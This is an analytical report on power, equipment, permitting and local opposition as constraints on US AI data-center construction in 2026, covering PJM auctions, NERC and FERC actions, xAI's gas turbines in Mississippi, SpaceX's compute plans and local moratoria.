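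The total capacity PJM bought rose by about 3,700 megawatts, but new construction and upgrades came to only 525 megawatts, barely enough for the example data center. PJM attributes most of the growth in gas capacity to higher accreditation of existing plants, conversions from coal, and plants that had not taken part in the previous auction.

Price is part of the problem. PJM, state governors and federal regulators agreed on a cap to protect customers, and both auctions hit it. PJM officials told reporters that the July price would have been about $555 without the cap, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. Capacity for 1 gigawatt costs $119 million a year at the capped price of $325, and would cost about $203 million at $555. SpaceX's AI business, which invested $7.7 billion in one quarter, could easily pay the higher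 price, but households in the region would have to pay it too.

A higher price might not have brought in many new plants for 2028 anyway. PJM normally holds these auctions three years ahead, but it is behind schedule and held the July auction less than two years before the capacity had to be available. A developer who hadn't ordered a turbine by then was probably too late. After the December auction, Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research blamed the lack of new plants partly on permits, financing, regulation and a shortage of gas turbines, according to Utility Dive.

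PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) calls the situation a "transition gap", meaning that demand has temporarily grown faster than construction. That fits the auction results, but PJM has an interest in describing its shortfall as temporary. In July it also planned a "backstop" purchase of capacity outside the normal auctions, which suggests it did not expect the usual market to close the gap soon enough.

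### Turbines, transformers and power lines

Gas plants are an obvious choice for customers that need power around the clock, but the supply of turbines limits how many can be built. Turbine blades are hard to make because they must survive gas hotter than their metal's melting point. Hoos's comment supports Musk on the shortage, but not on his claim that manufacturers had sold out through 2030. Manufacturers with full order books are still delivering turbines, but to customers who ordered years ago, so a new buyer has to wait or pay someone for an earlier place in line.

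Transformers cause delays even for projects that need no new power plant. A data center needs them to lower the voltage of incoming electricity, and a power plant needs them to raise the voltage of its output. Large transformers are mostly built to order, and utilities also want them as replacements for old equipment. A site also needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty circuit, before it can operate. A developer that builds its own plant to avoid connecting to the grid still has to buy most of this equipment.

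New transmission lines depend less on factories and more on permits. A long line crosses the land of many owners and may need approval from several authorities, and neighbors or other customers can challenge it at each stage. High prices can lead manufacturers to add production, but they do little to speed up a permit. A region with strong transmission links to its neighbors also needs fewer power plants, because it can import power when its own plants fall short.

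In its June slides, the IEA lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new power lines among the bottlenecks for data centers, with waits measured in years. It also lists memory and advanced packaging, which joins parts of a chip together, as bottlenecks in chip production. Smith and colleagues likewise describe the AI chip market as limited by the supply of silicon dies, the pieces that carry the circuits. This is evidence against Musk's prediction that chips would be piling up for lack of power by the end of 2026. Some companies may well have had idle chips, but the industry as a whole was short of both chips and power.

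### The outlook for the whole country

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid and publishes a ten-year assessment each winter. The latest, from January 2026, projects that summer peak demand across North America will grow by 224 gigawatts in ten years, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. A year earlier the projection was 132 gigawatts. Utility Dive reports that data centers account for most of the increase and that winter peaks should grow even more, by 246 gigawatts. NERC sees a high risk of insufficient reserves in PJM, Texas, the Midwest and parts of the Pacific Northwest.

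NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb (2026), testified in March that, according to its assessment, 13 of the 23 areas it studies face supply problems over the decade because plans for power plants and lines lag behind what data centers and other large users need.

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), of the consultancy Grid Strategies, dispute this picture in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. They argue that NERC leaves out power plants that will probably connect, gives too little credit to imports from neighboring regions, and relies on demand forecasts that can be too high. In the accompanying slides, Grid Strategies finds that every region could meet its summer peak in 2030, with reserves, if NERC corrected these points and data centers needed much less power than expected. That finding depends heavily on the last condition. The criticism of the demand forecasts is plausible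 given how developers file requests, but PJM's shortfalls are harder to dismiss because they show how little new supply owners offered.

NERC's short-term assessments were less alarming during 2026. It identified no high-risk regions for the summer, though analysts called this a reprieve and expected the data-center load to return by 2030, according to Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*. The expected return suggests that connection delays may partly explain the improved outlook, since a data center that has not yet connected puts no strain on the grid. NERC has also found that these delays complicate demand forecasting, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*.

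In November, NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of its 23 regions over the coming winter, but said that the supply outlook had improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The main danger was extreme weather. Parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short of power if a cold spell pushed gas pipelines or power lines to their limits (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). Federal regulators similarly found more generation than a year earlier, but a smaller margin for error because of data centers (The Times Leader, 2026, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*).

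The United States added power in 2026, and the grid served its existing customers. New data centers had to wait partly because grid operators were protecting those customers.

### Federal rules for large users

Responsibility for connecting a data center to the grid is split between the states, which regulate electricity sales to final customers such as data centers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. FERC had traditionally not regulated how large users connect. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy told FERC to consider national rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts.

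On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, rather than writing a single national rule. It found provisionally that their rules for large users were inadequate. According to Foley & Lardner, each operator had 60 days to defend its rules or propose changes, and could ask for a pause of up to 90 days. FERC wanted faster studies, clearer costs, and new kinds of service for users that bring their own generation or can cut their demand. It also told operators to respect existing deals. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports that commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose solutions itself if the operators failed to act.

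The orders changed no rules by themselves, and they do not apply to Texas or to regions without one of these operators, such as most of the Southeast. PJM had proposed cutting power during shortages to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC then rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

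*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes a new round of proposals that the operators filed on 16 November. PJM wants to study power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Applicants would have to show earlier that they had money and a real project. Users willing to limit their demand could receive interim service while the utility builds the upgrades. PJM asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

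Not all large electricity buyers welcome the plan. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association calls it a "mega queue" and argues that it would slow down both new power plants and customer connections. His worry is reasonable, since a combined study is larger and a problem with one project could hold up the others. PJM expects the stricter entry requirements to keep the group small enough. Nobody can tell which effect will be stronger until PJM has run the process at least once.

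### Which shortages may ease first

The study backlog could shrink soonest because it depends more on rules and staff than on construction. If FERC approves PJM's plan in March 2027, developers could begin to see shorter studies in 2028. They would learn sooner what the grid lacks, but they would still have to wait for it to be built. PJM admits that neither generation nor transmission is being added quickly enough, and says the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence.

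Generating capacity will probably recover at different times in different regions. In the Midwest, forecast additions have begun to outpace demand growth, according to another headline in Utility Dive's Trendline. After PJM's December 2025 auction, PJM executive Stu Bresler saw signs that the first shortfall would narrow before June 2027. The next shortfall was larger, and there is no sign yet of a recovery for 2028. PJM scheduled another auction for December 2026, covering the year from June 2029. Developers will have about seven months longer to build than they had after the July auction, so a third result with almost no new plants would be more worrying than the first two.

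Gas turbines will take longer if Musk's date of 2030 is right, and transmission lines may take even longer. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA says that bottlenecks make very fast growth in data-center demand less likely in the near term, but that investment in equipment and chip factories could allow higher growth after 2030. If growth does pick up, some of the new supply will go to data centers that the shortage had held back, so the wait for a grid connection may fall more slowly than the wait for a turbine.

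## How were builders, including SpaceX, getting power anyway?

When builders could not wait for the grid, they generated power beside their data centers, signed contracts with nuclear plants, or agreed to use less power during peak hours. SpaceX relied heavily on gas turbines. By October 2026, it planned to have about nine times as much computing on the ground at the end of 2027 as it had in June 2026.

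These alternatives usually cost more than ordinary grid power, but waiting can cost far more. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would give up $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue for each year it sat idle.

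### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. An engine burns the fuel in cylinders, as a truck engine does. The backlog is worst for the large turbines that utilities buy. Smaller turbines, often rented, can arrive on trailers and start running within months.

Small turbines turn perhaps 35 to 40 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with about 60 percent for a large modern plant that also uses the exhaust heat to make steam. But at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel for a small turbine would cost roughly $350,000 a year per megawatt, about 3 percent of the revenue in Cleanview's estimate. The larger drawbacks are air pollution, noise, the need for a pipeline, and the spare machines that a site without a grid connection must keep for breakdowns. In one of the biggest deals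 of this kind, the power company VoltaGrid announced in October 2025 that it would supply Oracle's data centers with 2.3 gigawatts of gas-fired generation.

Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they convert it to electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They are quieter and avoid most of the smog-forming pollution, though they still emit carbon dioxide. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, said in July 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. In January 2026 the utility American Electric Power disclosed a $2.65 billion order for about 900 megawatts of Bloom's cells. That is $2.9 million per megawatt, or about three months of revenue by Cleanview's estimate. Owners must also replace the cells every few years as they wear out. Bloom was aiming for factory output of only about 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026.

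### Solar panels with batteries

A data center can charge batteries from solar panels by day and run on the batteries at night. This setup needs no turbines or fuel, and a builder with land and permits can finish it in a year or two. But solar panels on the ground average well below their rated output, so 1 gigawatt of steady power takes 4 to 5 gigawatts of panels, plus about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night.

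At $1.20 per watt for installed panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, which are plausible US prices, the whole system would cost about $10 billion. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion, so the panels and batteries would add about a fifth. An AI company that expects to earn $10 billion or more a year from the gigawatt could afford that.

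Several cloudy days in a row are harder to cover, so most designs keep gas generators for them. Batteries large enough for a bad week would sit unused for most of the year. Builders have little experience with such systems at scale. In June 2025, the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened one in Nevada for the data-center company Crusoe, using old electric-car batteries. It supplies 12 megawatts, less than 1 percent of what SpaceX generates for Colossus 2.

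### Contracts with nuclear plants

Nuclear plants run around the clock, which suits data centers, but a new one takes many years to build. Technology companies have therefore signed contracts with existing plants. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of the 1,121-megawatt Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years, starting in 2027. Such a contract can keep an old plant from closing, but it adds almost nothing to the region's supply. If the plant would have kept running anyway, other customers must get their power elsewhere.

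Restarting a closed plant adds supply. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, is reviving an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its power for 20 years. Constellation put the cost at $1.6 billion when it announced the deal in 2024, and in 2025 it was aiming to restart the reactor in 2027. Analysts estimated that Microsoft would pay more than $100 per megawatt-hour, roughly twice the usual wholesale price at the time. The main drawback is that very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The plants that owners have chosen to revive, in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Iowa, total only a little over 2 gigawatts.

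### Using less during the busiest hours

Flexible loads can run mostly on existing power plants. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much flexible load US grids could take.

They used hourly demand in 22 of the largest balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand within an area. Together these serve 95 percent of US peak load, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. The researchers assumed that planners in each area were already prepared to serve demand as high as its past peaks. They then added the same amount of new demand to every hour of the year. Whenever the total exceeded the peak, the new users would have to cut back by the difference. The researchers kept adding demand until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new users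 would otherwise consume in a year.

| Share of the new users' yearly energy cut | Equivalent time completely off | New demand the grids could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 hours a year | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 hours a year | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 hours a year | 126 GW |

Most of the cuts would be partial, so they would affect more hours than the table suggests. Still, 76 gigawatts is about 10 percent of the nation's peak demand, according to Latitude Media, and more than three times the average draw of US data centers in 2024.

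The figures are best read as an upper limit, and Duke's Nicholas Institute calls the analysis a first-order estimate. The study does not model local transmission limits, which can keep power from reaching a particular site even when the region has plenty. It also assumes that the grid can serve its past peaks. In PJM, which failed to buy enough capacity for 2028, a flexible data center would probably have to accept more interruptions than the study implies. PJM has the most room of any area, with 18 gigawatts at the 0.5 percent level according to S&P Global, but its data centers could add about 30 gigawatts of demand by 2030.

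Data centers also have to be willing to cut back their use of grid power. The American Public Power Association lists three ways to do so: running on-site generators, moving work to other facilities, and reducing operations. All three cost money, but far less than waiting for a connection. Losing 0.5 percent of a year's revenue would cost $50,000 to $60,000 per megawatt by Cleanview's estimate, while waiting a year would cost 200 times as much. The bigger obstacles are contracts that promise customers uninterrupted service and air permits that limit how long diesel generators can run outside emergencies. Data centers often have the equipment already, as the sudden switch to backup generators in PJM's region on 22 July showed, though a grid operator would want them to switch gradually.

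Companies have begun to make data centers' power use more flexible. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut a 256-GPU cluster's power use by a quarter for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent work. Google has agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, to reduce or shift its data centers' demand when the grid is under stress. According to the Nicholas Institute, Google cited the Duke study. The rules for large users that grid operators proposed in November 2026 would make such arrangements more common.

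### Could power still slow the whole country down?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in late 2025 that power is unlikely to slow the US build-out much. It attributed the slow past growth in US electricity output to a lack of demand. Developers now have several ways to add power, including gas, solar with batteries, and flexible load, and when one is in short supply, they can turn to the others. AI companies can also afford to pay well above the normal price for power. On this view, scarcity raises costs and delays some projects but does not limit the total build-out.

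The best reply is that the alternatives are less independent than they look, and that money cannot buy all of them. A gas plant and a solar farm both need permits, transformers and switchgear. Spare grid capacity can be used only once. Trailer-mounted turbines, easy to find when a few companies want them, become much harder to find when everyone does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, but considers this lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints.

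Epoch AI probably has the stronger argument through 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's central forecast is that data centers will draw an average of 52 gigawatts more in 2030 than in 2024. In theory, the grid could supply nearly twice that much new load without any new power plants, if the load were flexible at the 0.5 percent level. Even if local limits ruled out half of it, on-site generation could plausibly fill much of the gap. But Musk has much faster growth in mind. At 200 gigawatts a year, data centers would use up the same room on the grid in about six months, and developers would then need new power plants for everything they built.

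### How xAI powered Colossus

xAI opened the first Colossus in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. The local utility could not supply enough power at first, so the company ran portable gas turbines beside the building. TVA approved 150 megawatts of grid power that November, and xAI installed Tesla batteries to smooth the sudden swings in demand that come with AI training. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines on the site in early 2025, none of which had an air permit. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15.

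xAI used the same method on a larger scale for Colossus 2, at its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a complaint that Stan (2026) describes in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the company installed turbines there between August and December 2025 and had at least 27 by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Gaffney reports that by July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, and that the plant's capacity was about 1,775 megawatts. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a somewhat lower count from that month, based on regulators' emails.

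In less than a year, xAI installed more than three times the 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades that PJM's July auction attracted across 13 states. This comparison slightly overstates xAI's lead because PJM counts only accredited capacity. Even so, xAI's expansion is hard to reconcile with the idea that builders cannot get turbines. Musk may be right that the large turbines are sold out through 2030, but his company found dozens of smaller ones.

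With Musk's 70 percent allowance for cooling and maintenance, the Southaven plant could power roughly 1 gigawatt of computers, a large part of the 1.4 gigawatts SpaceX had in June.

### The permit dispute in Mississippi

xAI could move this fast partly because Mississippi did not make it wait for air permits. In July 2025, Stan reports, the state's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

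The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce pollution rules in court. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At the time, it said the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. By November, the alleged emissions had risen to more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The increase roughly matches the plant's growth. In June, Southaven residents also filed a proposed class action over the noise, which they say has lowered their home values (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

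The federal government took xAI's side. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case, according to ABC News's *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026). The department argued that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official declared under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work, according to Gaffney. On 19 October the court refused to end the case. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has the power to end the suit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

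On 30 October, Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. She also rejected the argument that private suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The ruling lets the case go ahead but does not order xAI to turn anything off.

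The case matters beyond Southaven because other builders might want to copy the method. If courts generally agree with Brown, companies will have to get permits before they install turbines on trailers. That will slow the fastest way around the grid, but it may remain open, because equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from turbine exhaust is common and the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing would easily cover its cost. The outcome would support Musk's complaint that permits slow construction, but it would also show that much of xAI's speed came from skipping a step that protects the neighbors.

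### SpaceX's plans on the ground

SpaceX raised its targets for computing on the ground during 2026. On the 4 August earnings call, Musk said the company would have more than 2 gigawatts of computing by the end of the year and might have "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5" by the end of 2027. Griessel reports that on 10 September finance chief Bret Johnsen gave a slightly more cautious range of 5 to 10 gigawatts. On 20 October SpaceX raised the target again, to 13 gigawatts or more by the end of 2027, according to the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

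An analyst on the August call asked Musk how confident he was about permits, chips and turbines. Musk answered that SpaceX was starting projects totaling 20 gigawatts of power and cooling, due by the end of 2027. He expected perhaps a quarter of that to run late, which would leave about 15 gigawatts on schedule. He said the goal was to have "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs", since GPUs are so much more expensive. Later in the call, he said the current limit on AI was computer memory.

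Six months earlier, Musk had told Patel that chip output would soon exceed the industry's ability to power the chips. In August he expected his own company to have more power than chips. But the surplus may be smaller than he suggested. If his 70 percent rule applies, 15 gigawatts of power plants would support only about 9 gigawatts of computers, and the October target of 13 gigawatts would need 22 gigawatts of plants. Sites that take part of their power from the grid would need less generating capacity of their own, because the grid provides its own reserves.

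SpaceX may well miss the October target. It added about 0.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and would have to add almost seven times as much every quarter to go from 2 gigawatts to 13 during 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, writing in August for the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought SpaceX could realistically add 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027. Money could constrain SpaceX as much as power. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the new target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027, and SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. At SemiAnalysis's $50 billion per gigawatt, 11 more gigawatts would cost $550 billion.

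### A contradiction or a bridge?

These plans seem to undercut the rationale for Starmind. SpaceX says that electricity on Earth is increasingly hard to find, yet it expects to find many gigawatts in little more than a year. In February, Musk said that getting the first gigawatt running took a series of miracles, but on the August call he described data centers on the ground as "a trivial problem" compared with building reusable rockets.

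SpaceX can reply that it is building on the ground only to meet demand until orbital computing is available. It does not expect to launch its first AI1 satellites before late 2027, and it has customers now. Johnsen said on the August call that new computing was earning back its cost in less than a year. At that rate, a data center that opens in 2027 would be worth building even if SpaceX were certain that orbit would be cheaper by 2029. The investment on the ground is therefore weak evidence of whether the company believes in its orbital plan.

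SpaceX's conduct does contradict the short-term version of the power argument. The company expects to have more power than chips at the end of 2027, so it does not need satellites to get around an electricity shortage that year. Its conduct does not contradict the long-term version, because 13 gigawatts is still a small fraction of the 200 gigawatts a year that Musk wants the industry to add. If SpaceX succeeds, power might even run short sooner. Its 11 new gigawatts of computers would use about 7 gigawatts if they draw two-thirds of their rated power on average, and the Berkeley forecast has all US data centers together adding only about 9 a year. Either SpaceX will fall short, or demand will grow faster than that forecast and turbines, transformers and permits will become harder for everyone to get.

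Wang reports in *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* that Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to have about 8 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2028 and 16 by 2030, with very little of it in space. On that forecast, SpaceX would still be adding most of its computing on the ground a year or more after the date by which Musk expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI.

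## Do land, water and local opposition limit data centers more than power does?

Local opposition probably held back less computing in 2026 than shortages of power and equipment did, because developers had many other sites to choose from. Musk told the Baron conference in November that "the pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high," Rogers reports. He was right that opposition is widespread, and it stopped or delayed more US projects in 2026 than in any earlier year. Land and water are scarce only in some parts of the country.

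### How many projects opponents have stopped

The published counts differ mainly in what they include. Heatmap Pro, a research service, counts projects canceled after local opposition and found at least 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, also counts projects that opponents only delayed, so its totals are much higher. Its 2026 figures come from its own *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

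The climate company Carbon Direct has the clearest criteria, which Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*. It counts projects that are at least 100 megawatts or that the developer said were for AI, and leaves out those that failed for reasons other than local opposition, such as trouble connecting to the grid. The company has since renamed itself Relae, and McLaren (2026) summarizes its latest count in *Data center cancellations double*.

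| Counted by | Period | Projects | Announced size | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | at least 4.7 GW | Canceled |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024–May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
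| Relae | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The dollar values are a poor measure of lost computing. If Relae's $64 billion includes the chips, it equals about 1.3 gigawatts at SemiAnalysis's price of $50 billion per gigawatt. If it covers only land, buildings and power equipment, it could equal several times as much. Carbon Direct found a stated power figure for only 15 of its 46 projects, which totaled 8.2 gigawatts.

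Local governments seem to be becoming stricter. In Carbon Direct's data, developers withdrew 20 projects before a vote, while officials formally denied seven. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026, local governments stopped 11 through denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

### Do the projects come back?

Some canceled projects reappear at other sites. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) found that several large projects in Data Center Watch's first report had not faced local opposition. In one case, the company had withdrawn its proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a $1 billion project minutes before the council's vote in September 2025. According to Gutierrez, withdrawing let Google reapply after three months instead of the year required after a denial.

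Most developers also face no organized resistance. Heatmap found opposition to 99 of 770 planned data centers, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*, and about 40 percent of the projects that faced sustained opposition were canceled. Data Center Watch reports a higher share of disputed projects for the second quarter of 2026, more than half of the large developments it had begun to track. But Data Center Watch looks for disputes, so it may be more likely to notice a project once people are fighting over it.

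Data-center construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, according to data from the real-estate firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). Atlanta overtook northern Virginia as the busiest market for construction, which shows that builders can move. In May, the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six large data-center companies to $785 billion for 2026 and nearly $1 trillion for 2027, according to *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Fortune, 2026).

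The best evidence against Musk on this point is in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three projects total 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. But this comparison understates what the bans could do later, because many towns ban data centers before anyone has proposed one, and developers had already secured most of the sites that will open in 2027. A ban passed in 2026 mainly removes sites that could have opened in 2028 or later.

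Nobody has clearly measured how much capacity is late because of local opposition and how much because of power limits. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction, and blamed power limits, equipment shortages and opposition, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis rejects the popular claim that half of the US data centers due in 2026 are late, but confirms delays at particular sites, including one for Oracle that had permit problems.

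### Which bans are in force

By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Such a pause, called a moratorium, is usually meant to give officials time to write permanent rules. Counts of local bans and restrictions range from "more than 100" in *Data Center Legislation* (McGuireWoods, 2026), a law firm's September guide, to more than 300, reported by Tom's Hardware. Statewide bans are much rarer.

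| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more | In force from 14 July 2026 |
| Texas | Pause on new grid connections for data centers during an audit | Ordered 3 August 2026 |
| Maine | Moratorium above 20 MW until November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April 2026 |
| Virginia | Three-year moratorium from July 2027 | Proposed October 2026 |
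| United States | Moratorium on new construction | Proposed March 2026 |
| Monterey Park, California | Permanent ban | Approved by voters 3 June 2026 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Pause on rezoning and building applications | Extended to 30 June 2027 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, expects the pause there to last about a year, but her order has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The Texas order differs because the state is auditing large projects' demands on its grid. That order is partly a response to the power shortage, though Gaus (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas*, also attributes it to community pressure.

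Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

The Virginia proposal matters most for the industry because the state has the country's largest cluster of data centers. State senator Russet Perry, who represents part of that cluster, introduced Senate Bill 843 in October. Scott (2026) reports in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* that the bill would bar local governments from approving any rezoning, special-use permit or site plan for a data center from 1 July 2027. It would also block state permits for data centers and related energy infrastructure, according to *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (Krishnan,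 2026). Perry wants to use the three-year moratorium to plan how to handle the effects on the grid and on customers' bills.

The legislature has not voted on the bill, one of several moratorium proposals awaiting the session that begins in January 2027 (Virginia Mercury, *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*, 2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger prefers a milder plan that would end automatic local approval for data centers above 25 megawatts (Krishnan, *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom*, 2026).

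Pennsylvania has no moratorium, but under an August order, the state will not issue permits for a large data center until the developer has every local approval. McGuireWoods argues this effectively gives communities a veto. Memphis, where xAI built the first Colossus, has a pause in place while it works on permanent rules.

### What people object to

About 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their communities, according to a Gallup poll that McGuireWoods cites. A Heatmap Pro poll that Fortune (2026) reported in June also found seven in ten opposed, while a headline in TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the share at 59 percent. Supporters of tighter controls won 46 of 47 local ballot measures in 2026, according to figures from the election site Ballotpedia in Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers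 after midterm backlash*. Those votes somewhat overstate national opposition, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized.

People in different places object to data centers for different reasons. Heatmap reviewed press coverage of disputed projects in 2025 and found that water came up in more than 40 percent of cases, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. Residents also complain about noise, lost farmland and air pollution, as they did over xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven. In the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied closely, secrecy was the most consistent complaint. In Peculiar, Missouri, the board of aldermen voted 6–0 in April 2024 to rezone land for a data center. Six months later, after an outcry over nondisclosure agreements that hid the future user, the board removed data centers from the zoning code.

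Ways around the power shortage can increase local opposition. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico proposed a data-center campus with its own 3,500-megawatt gas plant, which would have caused local pollution that a grid connection would have avoided. Harvard researchers estimated that pollution from the plant would cause $625 million in health costs, and in April 2025 the county board rejected the rezoning 6–1.

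### Water and land

Many data centers shed heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, which takes about 1.5 liters for each kilowatt-hour of heat. A data center that drew a steady 250 megawatts and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 9 million liters (2.4 million gallons) a day, as much as roughly 8,000 American households use. The towers need more water to flush out minerals.

A data center can avoid evaporating water by pumping coolant through outdoor radiators and blowing air across them. This uses almost no water after the initial filling, but the fans and chillers need more electricity, especially on hot days. Saving water can therefore add to electricity demand when the grid has the least spare capacity. Developers often advertise "closed-loop" cooling, but the term may refer only to the pipes inside the building, while a tower outside still evaporates water.

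US data centers use little water by national standards. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in a 2024 report that they directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. That is less than 0.1 percent of what American farms withdraw for irrigation. Power plants use more water to supply the data centers, but even the combined total would not cause a national water shortage.

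A single town can still run short of water. In San Marcos, Texas, residents feared for the aquifer that feeds the local river, and the city turned down a proposed data center in 2025. The developer returned with stricter limits on water use, but the council rejected it again in February 2026. Better cooling could have saved the water residents first worried about, but by the second vote many opponents probably did not want the data center on any terms.

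Land is even less scarce. Fortune describes a 190-acre site for a 250-megawatt data center, or 760 acres per gigawatt. At that density, Musk's 200 gigawatts a year would take about 240 square miles annually, not counting land for power plants. That is roughly a quarter of Rhode Island's land area. Developers run short of sites because they need flat land near power lines and fiber-optic cables, where officials will approve the project. More power lines would create more suitable sites, but developers would still need local consent to use them.

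### Paying for consent

Local consent may depend partly on money, and AI companies have plenty to offer. Based on Cleanview's revenue estimate, 1 percent of a 1-gigawatt data center's revenue would be at least $100 million a year, or $2,000 per resident in a county of 50,000 people. President Trump has urged data center companies to pay communities a dividend in return for their support, according to an article that Rogers links to. Pennsylvania's August order offers faster state review to developers that meet certain conditions, including agreements to invest in local schools and infrastructure.

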